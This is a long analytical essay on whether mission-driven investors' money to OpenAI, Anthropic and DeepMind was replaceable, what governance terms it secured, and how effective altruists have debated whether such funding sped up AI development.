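Mission-driven investors supplied most of the $704 million that Anthropic had raised by the end of April 2022, though they accounted for almost none of the world's AI investment. FTX alone supplied about $500 million, or 71%. If the rest of the Series B and half of the Series A also came from mission-driven investors, their share was 91%.

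FTX's $500 million can be compared with several totals between these two. Stanford HAI puts 2022 private investment in generative AI, which produces text or images, at roughly $3 billion, while the 2025 edition of the AI Index implies nearly $4 billion.

| What FTX's money is compared with | Size | FTX's $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All corporate AI investment, 2015–2024 | $1,586 billion | 0.03% |
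| All corporate AI investment, 2022 | $253 billion | 0.2% |
| Private investment in AI, 2022 | $113 billion | 0.4% |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2022 | $3–4 billion | 13–17% |
| Anthropic's own funding to the end of April 2022 | $0.7 billion | 71% |

The right figure depends on the question. Total AI investment is the right one for judging whether these funders greatly increased funding for AI as a whole, and by that measure they can't have done so directly. Anthropic's own funding is the right one for judging how large a gap the company would have had to fill if they had all stayed away.

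Neither percentage is the replacement share, r. The investors in GAC Aion invested five times as much as FTX put into Anthropic, but they wanted part of a car maker, and there is no evidence that they would have considered a research lab. The rounds that Cohere, Adept and Inflection raised around that time are a better guide to r than any of these totals.

A ten-year total also compares early payments with money that nobody had yet invested. When Open Philanthropy made its grant in March 2017, investment over the previous two years had totaled $59 billion, under 4% of the ten-year total. Two-thirds of the total dates from 2021 or later. OpenAI could not have paid its staff in November 2017 with money that investors would give to AI companies in 2024. Including 2025 would add another $582 billion and make the early payments look even smaller by comparison, but it would not change how much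 money was available in 2017.

### Why a lab can be short of money in a boom

Plentiful capital makes a dollar replaceable when several other investors would have bought the same stake on similar terms. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a $183 billion valuation. If an investor with $100 million had dropped out, the others could probably have filled the gap within days, since it was less than 1% of the round. The general supply of capital matters much less for a lab with no lead investor.

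One reason is that investors herd, following one another's choices more than their own judgement. This can be sensible for a fund manager, because a loss on a company that everyone admired is easier to explain than a loss on an unfashionable lab. Herding makes money hard to replace until a respected investor has committed, and easy to replace afterwards. It can also make the market hot for only one kind of company.

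In 2023, funding for generative AI nearly octupled to $25.2 billion while private investment in AI as a whole fell, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). By later figures, investment in the rest of AI dropped by about $30 billion. Much of the new money went to very few companies. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the year's biggest investments. If the index counted that deal in full, it made up about two-fifths of all generative AI funding.

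Investment was also concentrated in 2025, a record year. Investors made 28 deals of more than $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024, but about four-fifths of the 5,505 deals were for less than $50 million. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was nearly 12% of all private investment. Even in a boom, the average company raises far less than a frontier lab needs.

Investors' preference for products has a similar effect. AI start-ups raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter of 2019, then a record, up from just over $1 billion in the first quarter of 2015, according to CB Insights data in the World Economic Forum's *AI funding grew 592% in four years*. That quarter's total was 55 times the donations that OpenAI's non-profit would receive in six years. Yet when OpenAI looked for commercial money in 2019, it found few willing venture investors. Unlike OpenAI, most start-ups could tell investors what they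 planned to sell.

### When money is not the scarce input

The market may also have plenty of money but not enough of what a lab needs to buy. Suppose chipmakers can supply only 1,000 AI chips this year, and labs have $30 million to spend on them. The price settles at $30,000 a chip. A donor then gives one lab another $3 million.

1. The labs now have $33 million for the same 1,000 chips, so the price rises to $33,000.
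2. The donor's $3 million buys 91 chips.
3. Everyone else's $30 million buys 909 chips instead of 1,000.

Nobody replaced or displaced the donor's money, so r is 0. The lab that received it has more chips than before, but the field as a whole has the same number, so the donor has only changed who does the research. In practice, chipmakers would respond to higher prices by expanding production, and the field would gain some chips after a year or two.

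The market of 2026 resembles this example in some ways. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta attributed part of an earlier budget increase to more expensive components. Some of the extra money is therefore buying the same equipment at a higher price.

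Researchers can be scarce in the same way. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI software for writing code, and paid $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. The licence was not exclusive, and Google already employed many people who could write such software, so much of the price was probably for the staff. When researchers are this scarce, a new lab's money mostly moves them from one employer to another. That could still matter a great deal if the new employer lets them work on something different.

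The shortage of researchers weakens the case against the early funders, even if no one else would have given the money. When OpenAI started in 2015, there were very few leading deep-learning researchers, and most of those it hired would otherwise have worked at Google, Facebook or a university. Its donors therefore added less to AI research than their spending suggests. But high salaries attract students to a field, so by the early 2020s some of the extra money had probably increased the supply of researchers.

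### What extra capital does to investors' choices

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They compared start-ups first funded when many young companies were getting money with those first funded in quieter periods.

Companies funded in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Careless investing alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have made the survivors do worse too.

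This pattern could arise because new technology increases both risky opportunities and venture funding. To isolate the effect of funding, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established, profitable companies. Pension funds and other large investors often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, without distinguishing much between buyouts and start-ups. When buyout funds raise more, venture funds therefore tend to raise more too, for reasons unrelated to new technology. This extra capital still shifted investors towards riskier and more novel companies. The same investors changed their behaviour over the cycle, and the most experienced changed it most.

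Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", and more radical ideas get money too. This supports the replacement argument for Anthropic's first round in 2021, but not for DeepMind's in 2010.

The extra money in a hot market can matter even when no single investor does. If enough investors left, venture funds would return to safer companies and the radical ones would go unfunded.

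Google's history gives an example of replacement in a hot market. In early 1999, near the height of the internet boom, Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in the company. It sold the stake for $4 billion in 2005. A partner at Bessemer Ventures, another well-known firm, passed up a chance to meet Google's founders. Bessemer's refusal did little harm because Sequoia was willing to invest. But Google already had a working search engine, and the study's sample consists of ordinary venture-backed start-ups. The median company in the sample that went public was worth $151 million at the time, about a third of Anthropic's valuation at its Series A.

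### Laboratories with famous founders, 2024 onwards

By 2024, leading researchers could raise enormous sums before they had anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June of that year. Within three months the company had raised $1 billion with about ten employees, though it had said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. One of the investors was Sequoia, which had earlier passed on Anthropic at a lower valuation.

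Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started with other former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Stanford HAI. This seed round was 16 times the size of Anthropic's Series A, at 26 times the valuation, although both companies had well-known people from OpenAI and no product. A $30 million donation, the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, would have added 1.5% to the round, and investors would very likely have supplied that money anyway.

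For founders with this reputation, then, r was close to 1 by 2024 or 2025, and investors no longer insisted on a product, as the replacement argument predicts. The same value doesn't apply to 2021, because investors learned a lot in between. Investors in Anthropic's Series A had to imagine a business that already existed by the time Thinking Machines raised money. The AI Index puts OpenAI's latest annualised revenue at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at about $19 billion.

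Cohere's fundraising shows how quickly investor opinion changed. The company raised $125 million in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and $270 million in June 2023, after it. Part of the increase reflects the work Cohere did between the two rounds, but its plan to sell language models to other businesses was much the same.

### Did the early labs make the market hot?

Sutskever and Murati both held senior posts at OpenAI, which had started on donations, so their fundraising doesn't prove that the donations were unnecessary. If the early labs made investors enthusiastic about AI, that enthusiasm is partly a result of the donations, and it is circular to use it as evidence that investors would have replaced them.

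The chain begins with Google's purchase of DeepMind. CB Insights wrote in early 2015 that the deal had helped show venture investors that they could make money in AI. The number of AI start-ups raising their first round rose markedly in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015, partly because its founders feared that Google, with DeepMind, would have a dangerous lead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and the boom in generative AI came in 2023.

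Some theory also supports the charge. *Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2021) models investors who dislike not knowing the odds. Such investors are more optimistic about an innovation when they can invest in several uncertain projects at once, so a wave of investment needs a critical mass of innovative companies. If AI worked like this, each early lab made it easier for the next one to raise money, and a funder who helped create the first few had an effect well beyond those labs.

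The DeepMind part of the chain matters less than it first seems to. Pure-play funding rose by $232 million in 2014, about 1% of the AI Index total for that year. Investors learned the same lesson from other purchases. Facebook, for instance, bought Wit.ai only three months after the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led its $3 million seed round. DeepMind's crucial early money came from Peter Thiel, who was not worried about AI risk, so even if its sale had a large effect, we would learn little from it about mission-driven funders.

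A broader reply is that the main technical steps needed none of this money. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they trained on two graphics cards made for video games. AlexNet convinced many researchers that deep learning worked. Google started Google Brain in 2011 with its own money, and Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Sutskever was one of the three researchers who created AlexNet, so he was famous in the field before OpenAI existed.

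The yearly totals partly support this reply. AI investment rose sevenfold between 2013 and 2019, before OpenAI had sold anything, and the 2021 peak of $361 billion came more than a year before ChatGPT. Most of that investment had causes other than OpenAI, including very low interest rates. Investors in medical software or self-driving cars already thought machine learning was useful.

But Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money in the much smaller market for labs that build general models, and ChatGPT seems to have made an enormous difference there. Private funding for generative AI rose from $3 billion or $4 billion in 2022 to about $171 billion in 2025. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but did not release a chatbot to the general public until after OpenAI had. Without OpenAI, someone would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually, since the transformer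 was public and several companies were training large models, but we can only guess how long that would have taken.

Suppose it would have taken another 18 months, and that the boom in funding for labs would have come 18 months later too. The section on OpenAI put the chance that the lab would have closed without Open Philanthropy's grant at between 0.02 and 0.1, so the grant brought the boom forward by between 11 days and eight weeks on average. The chance that OpenAI would never have existed without Elon Musk's money was between 0.2 and 0.4, so his money brought the boom forward by an average of about three and a half to seven months. These figures are somewhat too low because they leave out cases in which OpenAI survived but moved more slowly.

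The circularity objection is therefore fairly serious for Musk, whose money was mission-driven but not EA-linked. It is weak for Open Philanthropy and hardly applies to FTX's investment in Anthropic, because the 2023 boom followed OpenAI's product and would have come even if Anthropic had remained small. Anthropic's revenue is now one reason investors fund labs, so its early backers may have contributed more to the 2025 surge than to the 2023 boom.

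If circularity is a worry, the safest evidence is what investors did before a payment or independently of the labs in question. For Anthropic's Series A, that evidence is the general venture boom of 2021, which suggests a fairly high r. For OpenAI, it is the AI market of 2017, which was worth $54 billion. OpenAI, a non-profit with no shares to sell, still struggled to collect $33 million that year.

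## Did mission-driven money buy terms that other money would not have?

A lab with plenty of other offers loses little by turning a funder down, so it has little reason to grant that funder a board seat or a promise about safety. But if the lab could have raised the money elsewhere, the terms are the main thing the funder could have changed.

Suppose a funder worried about AI offers a lab $30 million for a stake, on condition that the lab delays risky releases. The founders expect the delays to cost $5 million. An ordinary investor offers $24 million for the same stake with no conditions. The founders accept the condition, because they come out $1 million ahead. If the ordinary investor had offered $28 million, they would have refused it unless the delays were worth at least $3 million to them for their own sake. In general, a lab accepts terms if:

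cost of the terms ≤ D × (1 − r) + v

The first term, D × (1 − r), is the extra funding from the earlier formula, and v is what the founders would give up to have the terms anyway. When others would have supplied nearly all the money, r is close to 1 and the first term is close to 0, so the funder can get only terms that the founders would have been willing to adopt on their own.

A funder can therefore buy terms when cash is short, since r is then low for a few months. A funder's money can also matter when the founders want the terms but other investors would object. The formula leaves out this case because it assumes that the ordinary investor demands nothing. If that investor wants control of the board and a quick product, a more tolerant funder can let the founders do what they already wanted.

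### DeepMind's safety board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised, at the founders' request, to set up a board to oversee the safety and ethics of their work and not to use their technology for weapons. Jaan Tallinn was a DeepMind director until the sale and presumably approved, but there is no public sign that he or any other investor made these promises a condition of selling. DeepMind had cash in the bank and more than one bidder, so its founders could ask for something besides money.

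The outside board appears to have met only once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk came away unimpressed, and by the end of the year he and Reid Hoffman, who also attended, were backing OpenAI. Hodson describes a stronger agreement that would put any general intelligence DeepMind built under the control of a panel that included all three founders. Neither company published it, so outsiders can't tell how far it would bind Google.

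DeepMind's founders spent several years seeking more independence from Google. One plan would have made DeepMind a separate company with a legal duty to the public and no ordinary shareholders, while Google kept funding it. Google ended the talks in 2021. It already owned all the shares and supplied the computers, so it had little to gain from giving up control. Reid Hoffman had offered $1 billion to help DeepMind leave, but that could not replace Google's resources.

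In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined group. In 2025 it dropped its 2018 company-wide pledge not to build AI for weapons. That pledge was separate from Google's earlier promise to DeepMind, but its removal makes it doubtful that much of the earlier promise remains.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy asked for its terms at OpenAI. It proposed the partnership that gave Holden Karnofsky his board seat. Its first payment covered about a third of the lab's spending for a year, so OpenAI had a financial reason to agree.

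OpenAI's leaders probably gave up little at first by granting Karnofsky the board seat, because they wanted much of what he wanted. Open Philanthropy described them as "highly value-aligned with us". It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By March 2017, it knew of no clear disagreements.

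Open Philanthropy also said it would judge the partnership by whether its involvement had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. It planned to review this informally each year and more closely when the three-year grant ended. There is little public evidence on this question. Dustin Moskovitz says that Karnofsky got the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. According to one second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher thought the board seat had led to improvements that she was not free to describe.

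Musk, a larger donor than Open Philanthropy, asked for much more and got none of it. The other founders refused to give him control in the autumn of 2017, and Open Philanthropy's money helped them hold out. A funder with modest demands may therefore have protected the lab from a more demanding one.

### What did the seat cost Open Philanthropy?

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Some people concluded that Open Philanthropy had bought the seat cheaply. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Benjamin Ross Hoffman, 2017) argues instead that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have given up the seat for something else, most obviously the approval of a leading funder of AI safety work. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other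 AI safety grants combined.

Hoffman thought that someone deciding a year later where to put resources to help with AI safety would take the grant as an endorsement of OpenAI. If the other safety groups that Open Philanthropy funded had also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, the endorsement would look like a consensus.

One commenter on the post objected that OpenAI might not have received all the money it had been pledged, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what it could actually spend. OpenAI's tax filings have since proved the commenter right. Hoffman replied that the grant would then have substantially enlarged an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous, which he thought was no better. His reply is fair, but it no longer supports his original inference that the low price of the seat showed OpenAI wanted approval. If OpenAI needed the money, that need is enough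 to explain why it offered the seat.

Another commenter doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and was hiring the people it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only so that it could turn other organisations away. Hoffman thought much of this was probably true, but argued that a lab that wants only advice can invite the adviser to visit, whereas a donor with a board seat is visibly supporting the project.

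Open Philanthropy also expected that working with a leading lab would, among other benefits, raise the profile and legitimacy of research on AI risk, which many AI researchers did not take seriously. Hoffman counts what OpenAI gained from the association but not what safety research may have gained. Nobody has measured either gain, and both could have been large.

The board seat OpenAI gave up is weak evidence that it was desperate. Years later, Moskovitz disagreed with an EA Forum user who had reasoned that a board seat is a lot to give away, so OpenAI must have been unable to raise money on better terms. He replied that a seat isn't an especially large concession, and that young organisations normally offer seats to their major backers and want to be on good terms with them. Other labs also gave seats to backers. Founders Fund and Tallinn both had seats at DeepMind, Moskovitz himself had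 one at Vicarious, and Spark Capital got one at Anthropic.

The seat could still have mattered. A start-up's shareholders can usually replace its directors, but OpenAI's non-profit had no shareholders to replace or overrule its directors, who chose their own successors. One vote on that board therefore carried more power than a vote on most start-up boards. Moskovitz's reply also does not address Hoffman's main worry, because even a routine seat can signal approval.

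### The board after Karnofsky

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but she did not represent Open Philanthropy. In its published account of the grant, Open Philanthropy did not mention a right to name a successor.

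The directors most concerned with safety did not always know what the company was doing. Toner has said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. If so, any influence the seat still had did not affect the release that did most to start the generative AI boom.

On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted for the dismissal. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman. If an ally of Altman's had held Toner's seat, the vote would have split three to three and he would probably have kept his job. So if her appointment does trace back to Karnofsky's seat, the grant probably determined the outcome.

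The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Microsoft had no vote on the non-profit's board, but it had the money and computers to employ almost the whole staff. The directors could lawfully keep Altman out, but the lab would have lost nearly all its staff.

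Ordinary investors later used their money to push for terms too. The agreement for OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 allowed the Japanese investor SoftBank to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion by refusing, which under the formula above would justify very large concessions.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public-benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control but gave up that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general also secured a commitment that a safety committee of the non-profit could halt a model's release.

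The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI had started as a charity, and a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose. If venture funds had paid for an ordinary company in 2015, no public official would have had this power over it. OpenAI's charitable form therefore lasted longer than Karnofsky's seat. But the donors didn't impose it. Musk, the largest donor, had suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it might work better.

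Even these protections may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

### Anthropic's trust and its classes of shares

Anthropic has been a public-benefit corporation since it started. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety, but does much less to compel them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

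The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, has more power because it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to a post by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic said in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. After the company sold shares to the public in November, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, though one of those choices needs additional approval (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

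The table shows how Anthropic divides money from votes. It draws on Zinner and on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Held by | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
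| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On a few matters only |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most shareholder proposals. An investor who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have just under 5% of that vote. The founders' company votes the way a majority of its members choose, so four people can decide any general vote. The seven founders own only about 9% of the company, based on the shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

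Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering, and Google owned 13.4%. Together they hold a bigger financial stake than the founders but cannot vote on ordinary shareholder matters. These limits mostly depend on who holds the shares, because if Amazon sold Class N shares to an unrelated investor, they would generally become voting Class A shares.

Several of Anthropic's large shareholders have another means of influence because they supply its chips and computing. Zinner notes that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. There is no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to put pressure on the company. But Microsoft's resources decided the outcome at OpenAI in November 2023, even though Microsoft had no vote there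 either.

The trust's independence also has limits. Existing trustees choose new ones, which keeps investors out but makes the trustees answerable to almost nobody. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

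The trust should matter more once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Replacing the whole board would take years, which would make a hostile takeover harder.

### Would ordinary investors have agreed to this?

Anthropic's founders designed these arrangements, and nothing published suggests that Tallinn, Moskovitz or Sam Bankman-Fried insisted on them. The founders had already left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so they personally lose less than most founders would when the company turns down profitable work. In the formula, v was therefore high from the beginning.

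People connected with effective altruism had some influence at Anthropic without paying for it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, although Open Philanthropy had not invested. Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, who then ran an umbrella charity for effective altruist projects, were among the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders knew these people and would probably have wanted their advice whoever had invested.

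Ordinary investors accepted the trust too. Anthropic created the trust's special share around the time of its Series C in 2023, so Spark invested in a company whose founders planned to let outsiders choose most of the directors. Anthropic had little revenue then and could not dictate terms to everyone, so Spark's investment is better evidence that ordinary investors would accept the trust than anything from later years, when Anthropic was richer.

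By 2026 investors had almost no power to object to the terms. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that the company sold them in November at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and that buyers wanted nearly seven times as many as were available. The price might have been higher with ordinary voting rights, but the limits didn't drive buyers away.

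Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Large companies have their own reasons to accept shares without votes. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, and a stake without votes or a board seat is easier to defend. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 while regulators were taking an interest. FTX's shares in Anthropic also carried no votes, so accepting non-voting shares is weak evidence of whether a buyer cared about safety.

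Venture firms in 2021 would have faced a different choice from these investors, because the trust did not yet exist and Anthropic had raised nothing. A firm leading that round might have insisted on the usual right of shareholders to elect most of the board. The founders could have refused and looked for another lead, or accepted and tried to renegotiate when they had more bargaining power. Perhaps there was a 70% chance that they would still have ended up with something like the present trust. If so, the early mission-driven investors raised that chance by at most 30 percentage points, by leaving the founders free to design the trust.

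### Tallinn's reasons and later doubts

Tallinn has described investing in AI labs as a way to stay close to the people building the technology and to argue for caution from the inside. This is consistent with the replacement argument. If Anthropic was going to raise the money anyway, his investment hardly sped it up, and it gave the company a worried shareholder instead of an indifferent one. But if he was easy to replace, he also had less leverage over the founders when they disagreed.

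He had doubts within two years, telling Semafor in 2023 that his strategy of steering AI companies by investing in them had not worked as he had hoped. He was glad that a safety-focused lab existed, but he also saw Anthropic as a form of proliferation because it added another company able to build the most powerful systems.

In March of that year Tallinn signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group he had co-founded that works on risks from new technology. The signers asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic, whose first funding round Tallinn had led, did not announce a pause. A year later it released Claude 3 and said the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most common tests.

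## How have effective altruists argued about funding labs?

Others besides Tallinn had second thoughts in 2023. ChatGPT had made the race between labs obvious, and people in and around effective altruism began to argue openly about whether they had helped start it.

In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, mentioned on a podcast that the writer Michael Nielsen thought effective altruists' worries about AI might have helped cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse the idea, but he said he hadn't seen the movement grapple with it much. Eliezer Yudkowsky was much harsher, writing that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". A forum post that year quoted Berger and Yudkowsky and asked why readers weren't alarmed. It listed steps an alarmed reader might take, such as giving OpenAI no more money and no longer endorsing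 its jobs outside safety. The post didn't advocate these steps, but asked why readers weren't taking them.

Few people discussed the argument at the time. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI safety research, mentions only a handful of earlier discussions, and its author admits downvoting a post for fear of alienating OpenAI. A former OpenAI employee who replied to the 2021 post said that people with inside experience and a bad impression felt unable to speak freely. The lack of discussion before ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence that people approved, as Hoffman had warned in 2017.

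### A less careful company in OpenAI's place

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky defended OpenAI in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Podcast). He guessed that if OpenAI didn't exist, another company would be doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal, but he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents. He defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI on a separate ground, that much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

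His verdict on the grant is unclear. According to the transcript, he does not look back on it "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The contrast suggests that the first "not" is a slip and that he did consider it one of the better grants. One forum reader took the interview to mean that he was very uncertain.

Karnofsky's defence of OpenAI, whoever its donors were, depends on a less careful lab replacing it at about the same time. Google is the obvious candidate, but it was slower than OpenAI to offer the public a chatbot, so without OpenAI the leading lab might have been slower rather than more reckless. A new company with no interest in safety could also have replaced OpenAI, though it would have had to recruit from the same small group of researchers.

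Karnofsky also had a more general reason to support careful labs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he named a successful and careful AI lab as one of four things that could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. The others were research on keeping AI under control, standards and monitoring, and information security. He had a personal interest in the question because his wife had co-founded Anthropic.

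A lab that is careful when it first raises money may not stay careful. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), a critical post, recalls that in 2022 Dario Amodei said Anthropic should work close to the state of the art without racing ahead or building larger models than other companies. By February 2026 Anthropic was a frontier company worth $380 billion. That doesn't prove it had become careless, but an investor in 2021 could only guess how the founders would behave once they had rivals and billions of dollars at stake.

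### The charge that the community sped AI up

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace made the best-known version of the charge. They ran Lightcone, which opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and effective altruism. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces the messages in which they told the office's users why they were closing it. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted part of these messages in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The quoted passage credits the writer's own circles with a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and with a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The writer would have preferred a world without the three labs, but was quite uncertain about this.

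This charge covers ideas, introductions and recruits as well as money, so the replacement argument applies to only part of it. One commenter accepted the charge for Anthropic but wanted more evidence for OpenAI, saying that key people having met at the movement's events didn't show that OpenAI's existence depended on those meetings. In another exchange, one person guessed that effective altruism had made OpenAI's founding perhaps 5% more likely, and another put it at over 50%. The higher figure included the influence of writers such as Nick Bostrom, some of whose work came before the movement had a name. The first person asked whether the movement would have claimed Bostrom's influence as its own if the results had been good, and conceded that the same rule should apply if they were bad.

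Cowen was less troubled by faster progress. He replied that nobody can separate interest in AI safety from AI progress, because without progress there would be no real interest in safety. Karnofsky's history partly supports this. In 2014 he saw no useful way to work on AI risk, and he told Patel that advances in AI since then explained close to half of his change of mind. But Yudkowsky and Tallinn were worried well before deep learning took off, so some interest in safety would have existed anyway.

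In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research programmes, listed the early payments to the three labs and asked what would have happened without them. He included Tallinn among DeepMind's seed investors, which Tallinn says is wrong. In 2025 Ellen argued that Anthropic's early researchers had in effect been moderate accelerationists. He thought it plausible that nobody would have developed a product like ChatGPT if Dario Amodei and his colleagues had not scaled up OpenAI's GPT models.

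One reader agreed that GPT-3 had sped up AI, but argued that an earlier start was safer. Chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains large language models on them. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a company that starts six years later can immediately train a model using eight times as much computing power for the same money. After a later start, AI would arrive later but improve much more suddenly, and researchers would have less time to study each stage.

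Ellen replied that the race after ChatGPT had led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips. The reader accepted this but still thought that an earlier start meant slower progress later. The largest cloud and internet companies have raised their capital spending steeply since ChatGPT came out, largely because of AI, which favours Ellen's view. The early start therefore did more than use up chips that would have existed anyway.

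### Trading a little speed for more attention to safety

In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the OpenAI grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made, judged by the good that would not have happened without it. He thought the board seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI and had cost little money. The main drawback he could imagine was that the grant had served as an endorsement of OpenAI and encouraged people to work there.

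Another forum user objected that he had left out how the grant might speed up the AI race. This user wrote that even a 0.001% contribution to the race could make the grant strongly harmful. That led to a thought experiment in which the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. One participant called that an amazingly good trade, but another thought the real speed-up was far greater than 0.001%. The objector then guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the 5% increase in focus on alignment, but admitted that a decent argument could change the answer.

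Nobody in the exchange said what 5% meant. Suppose OpenAI had 100 researchers for the three years of the grant. Moving five of them to safety would add 15 researcher-years of safety work. But if 20 already worked on safety and the grant raised that number by 5%, it would add one person, or three researcher-years.

The loss from AI arriving sooner can also be measured in researcher-years. Suppose advanced AI would have arrived 20 years after the grant, with 300 people working on safety at that point. If it arrives a month early, the world loses a month of their work, or 25 researcher-years. The last two rows of the table use the earlier estimate that going without the grant would have meant a setback of one to two and a half months.

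| Speed-up | Time lost | Researcher-years lost | Net result if the grant added 15 | Net result if it added 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Under 2 hours | 0.06 | +15 | +3 |
| 0.1% | 7 days | 6 | +9 | −3 |
| 0.4% | 1 month | 25 | −10 | −22 |
| 1% | 2.5 months | 63 | −48 | −60 |

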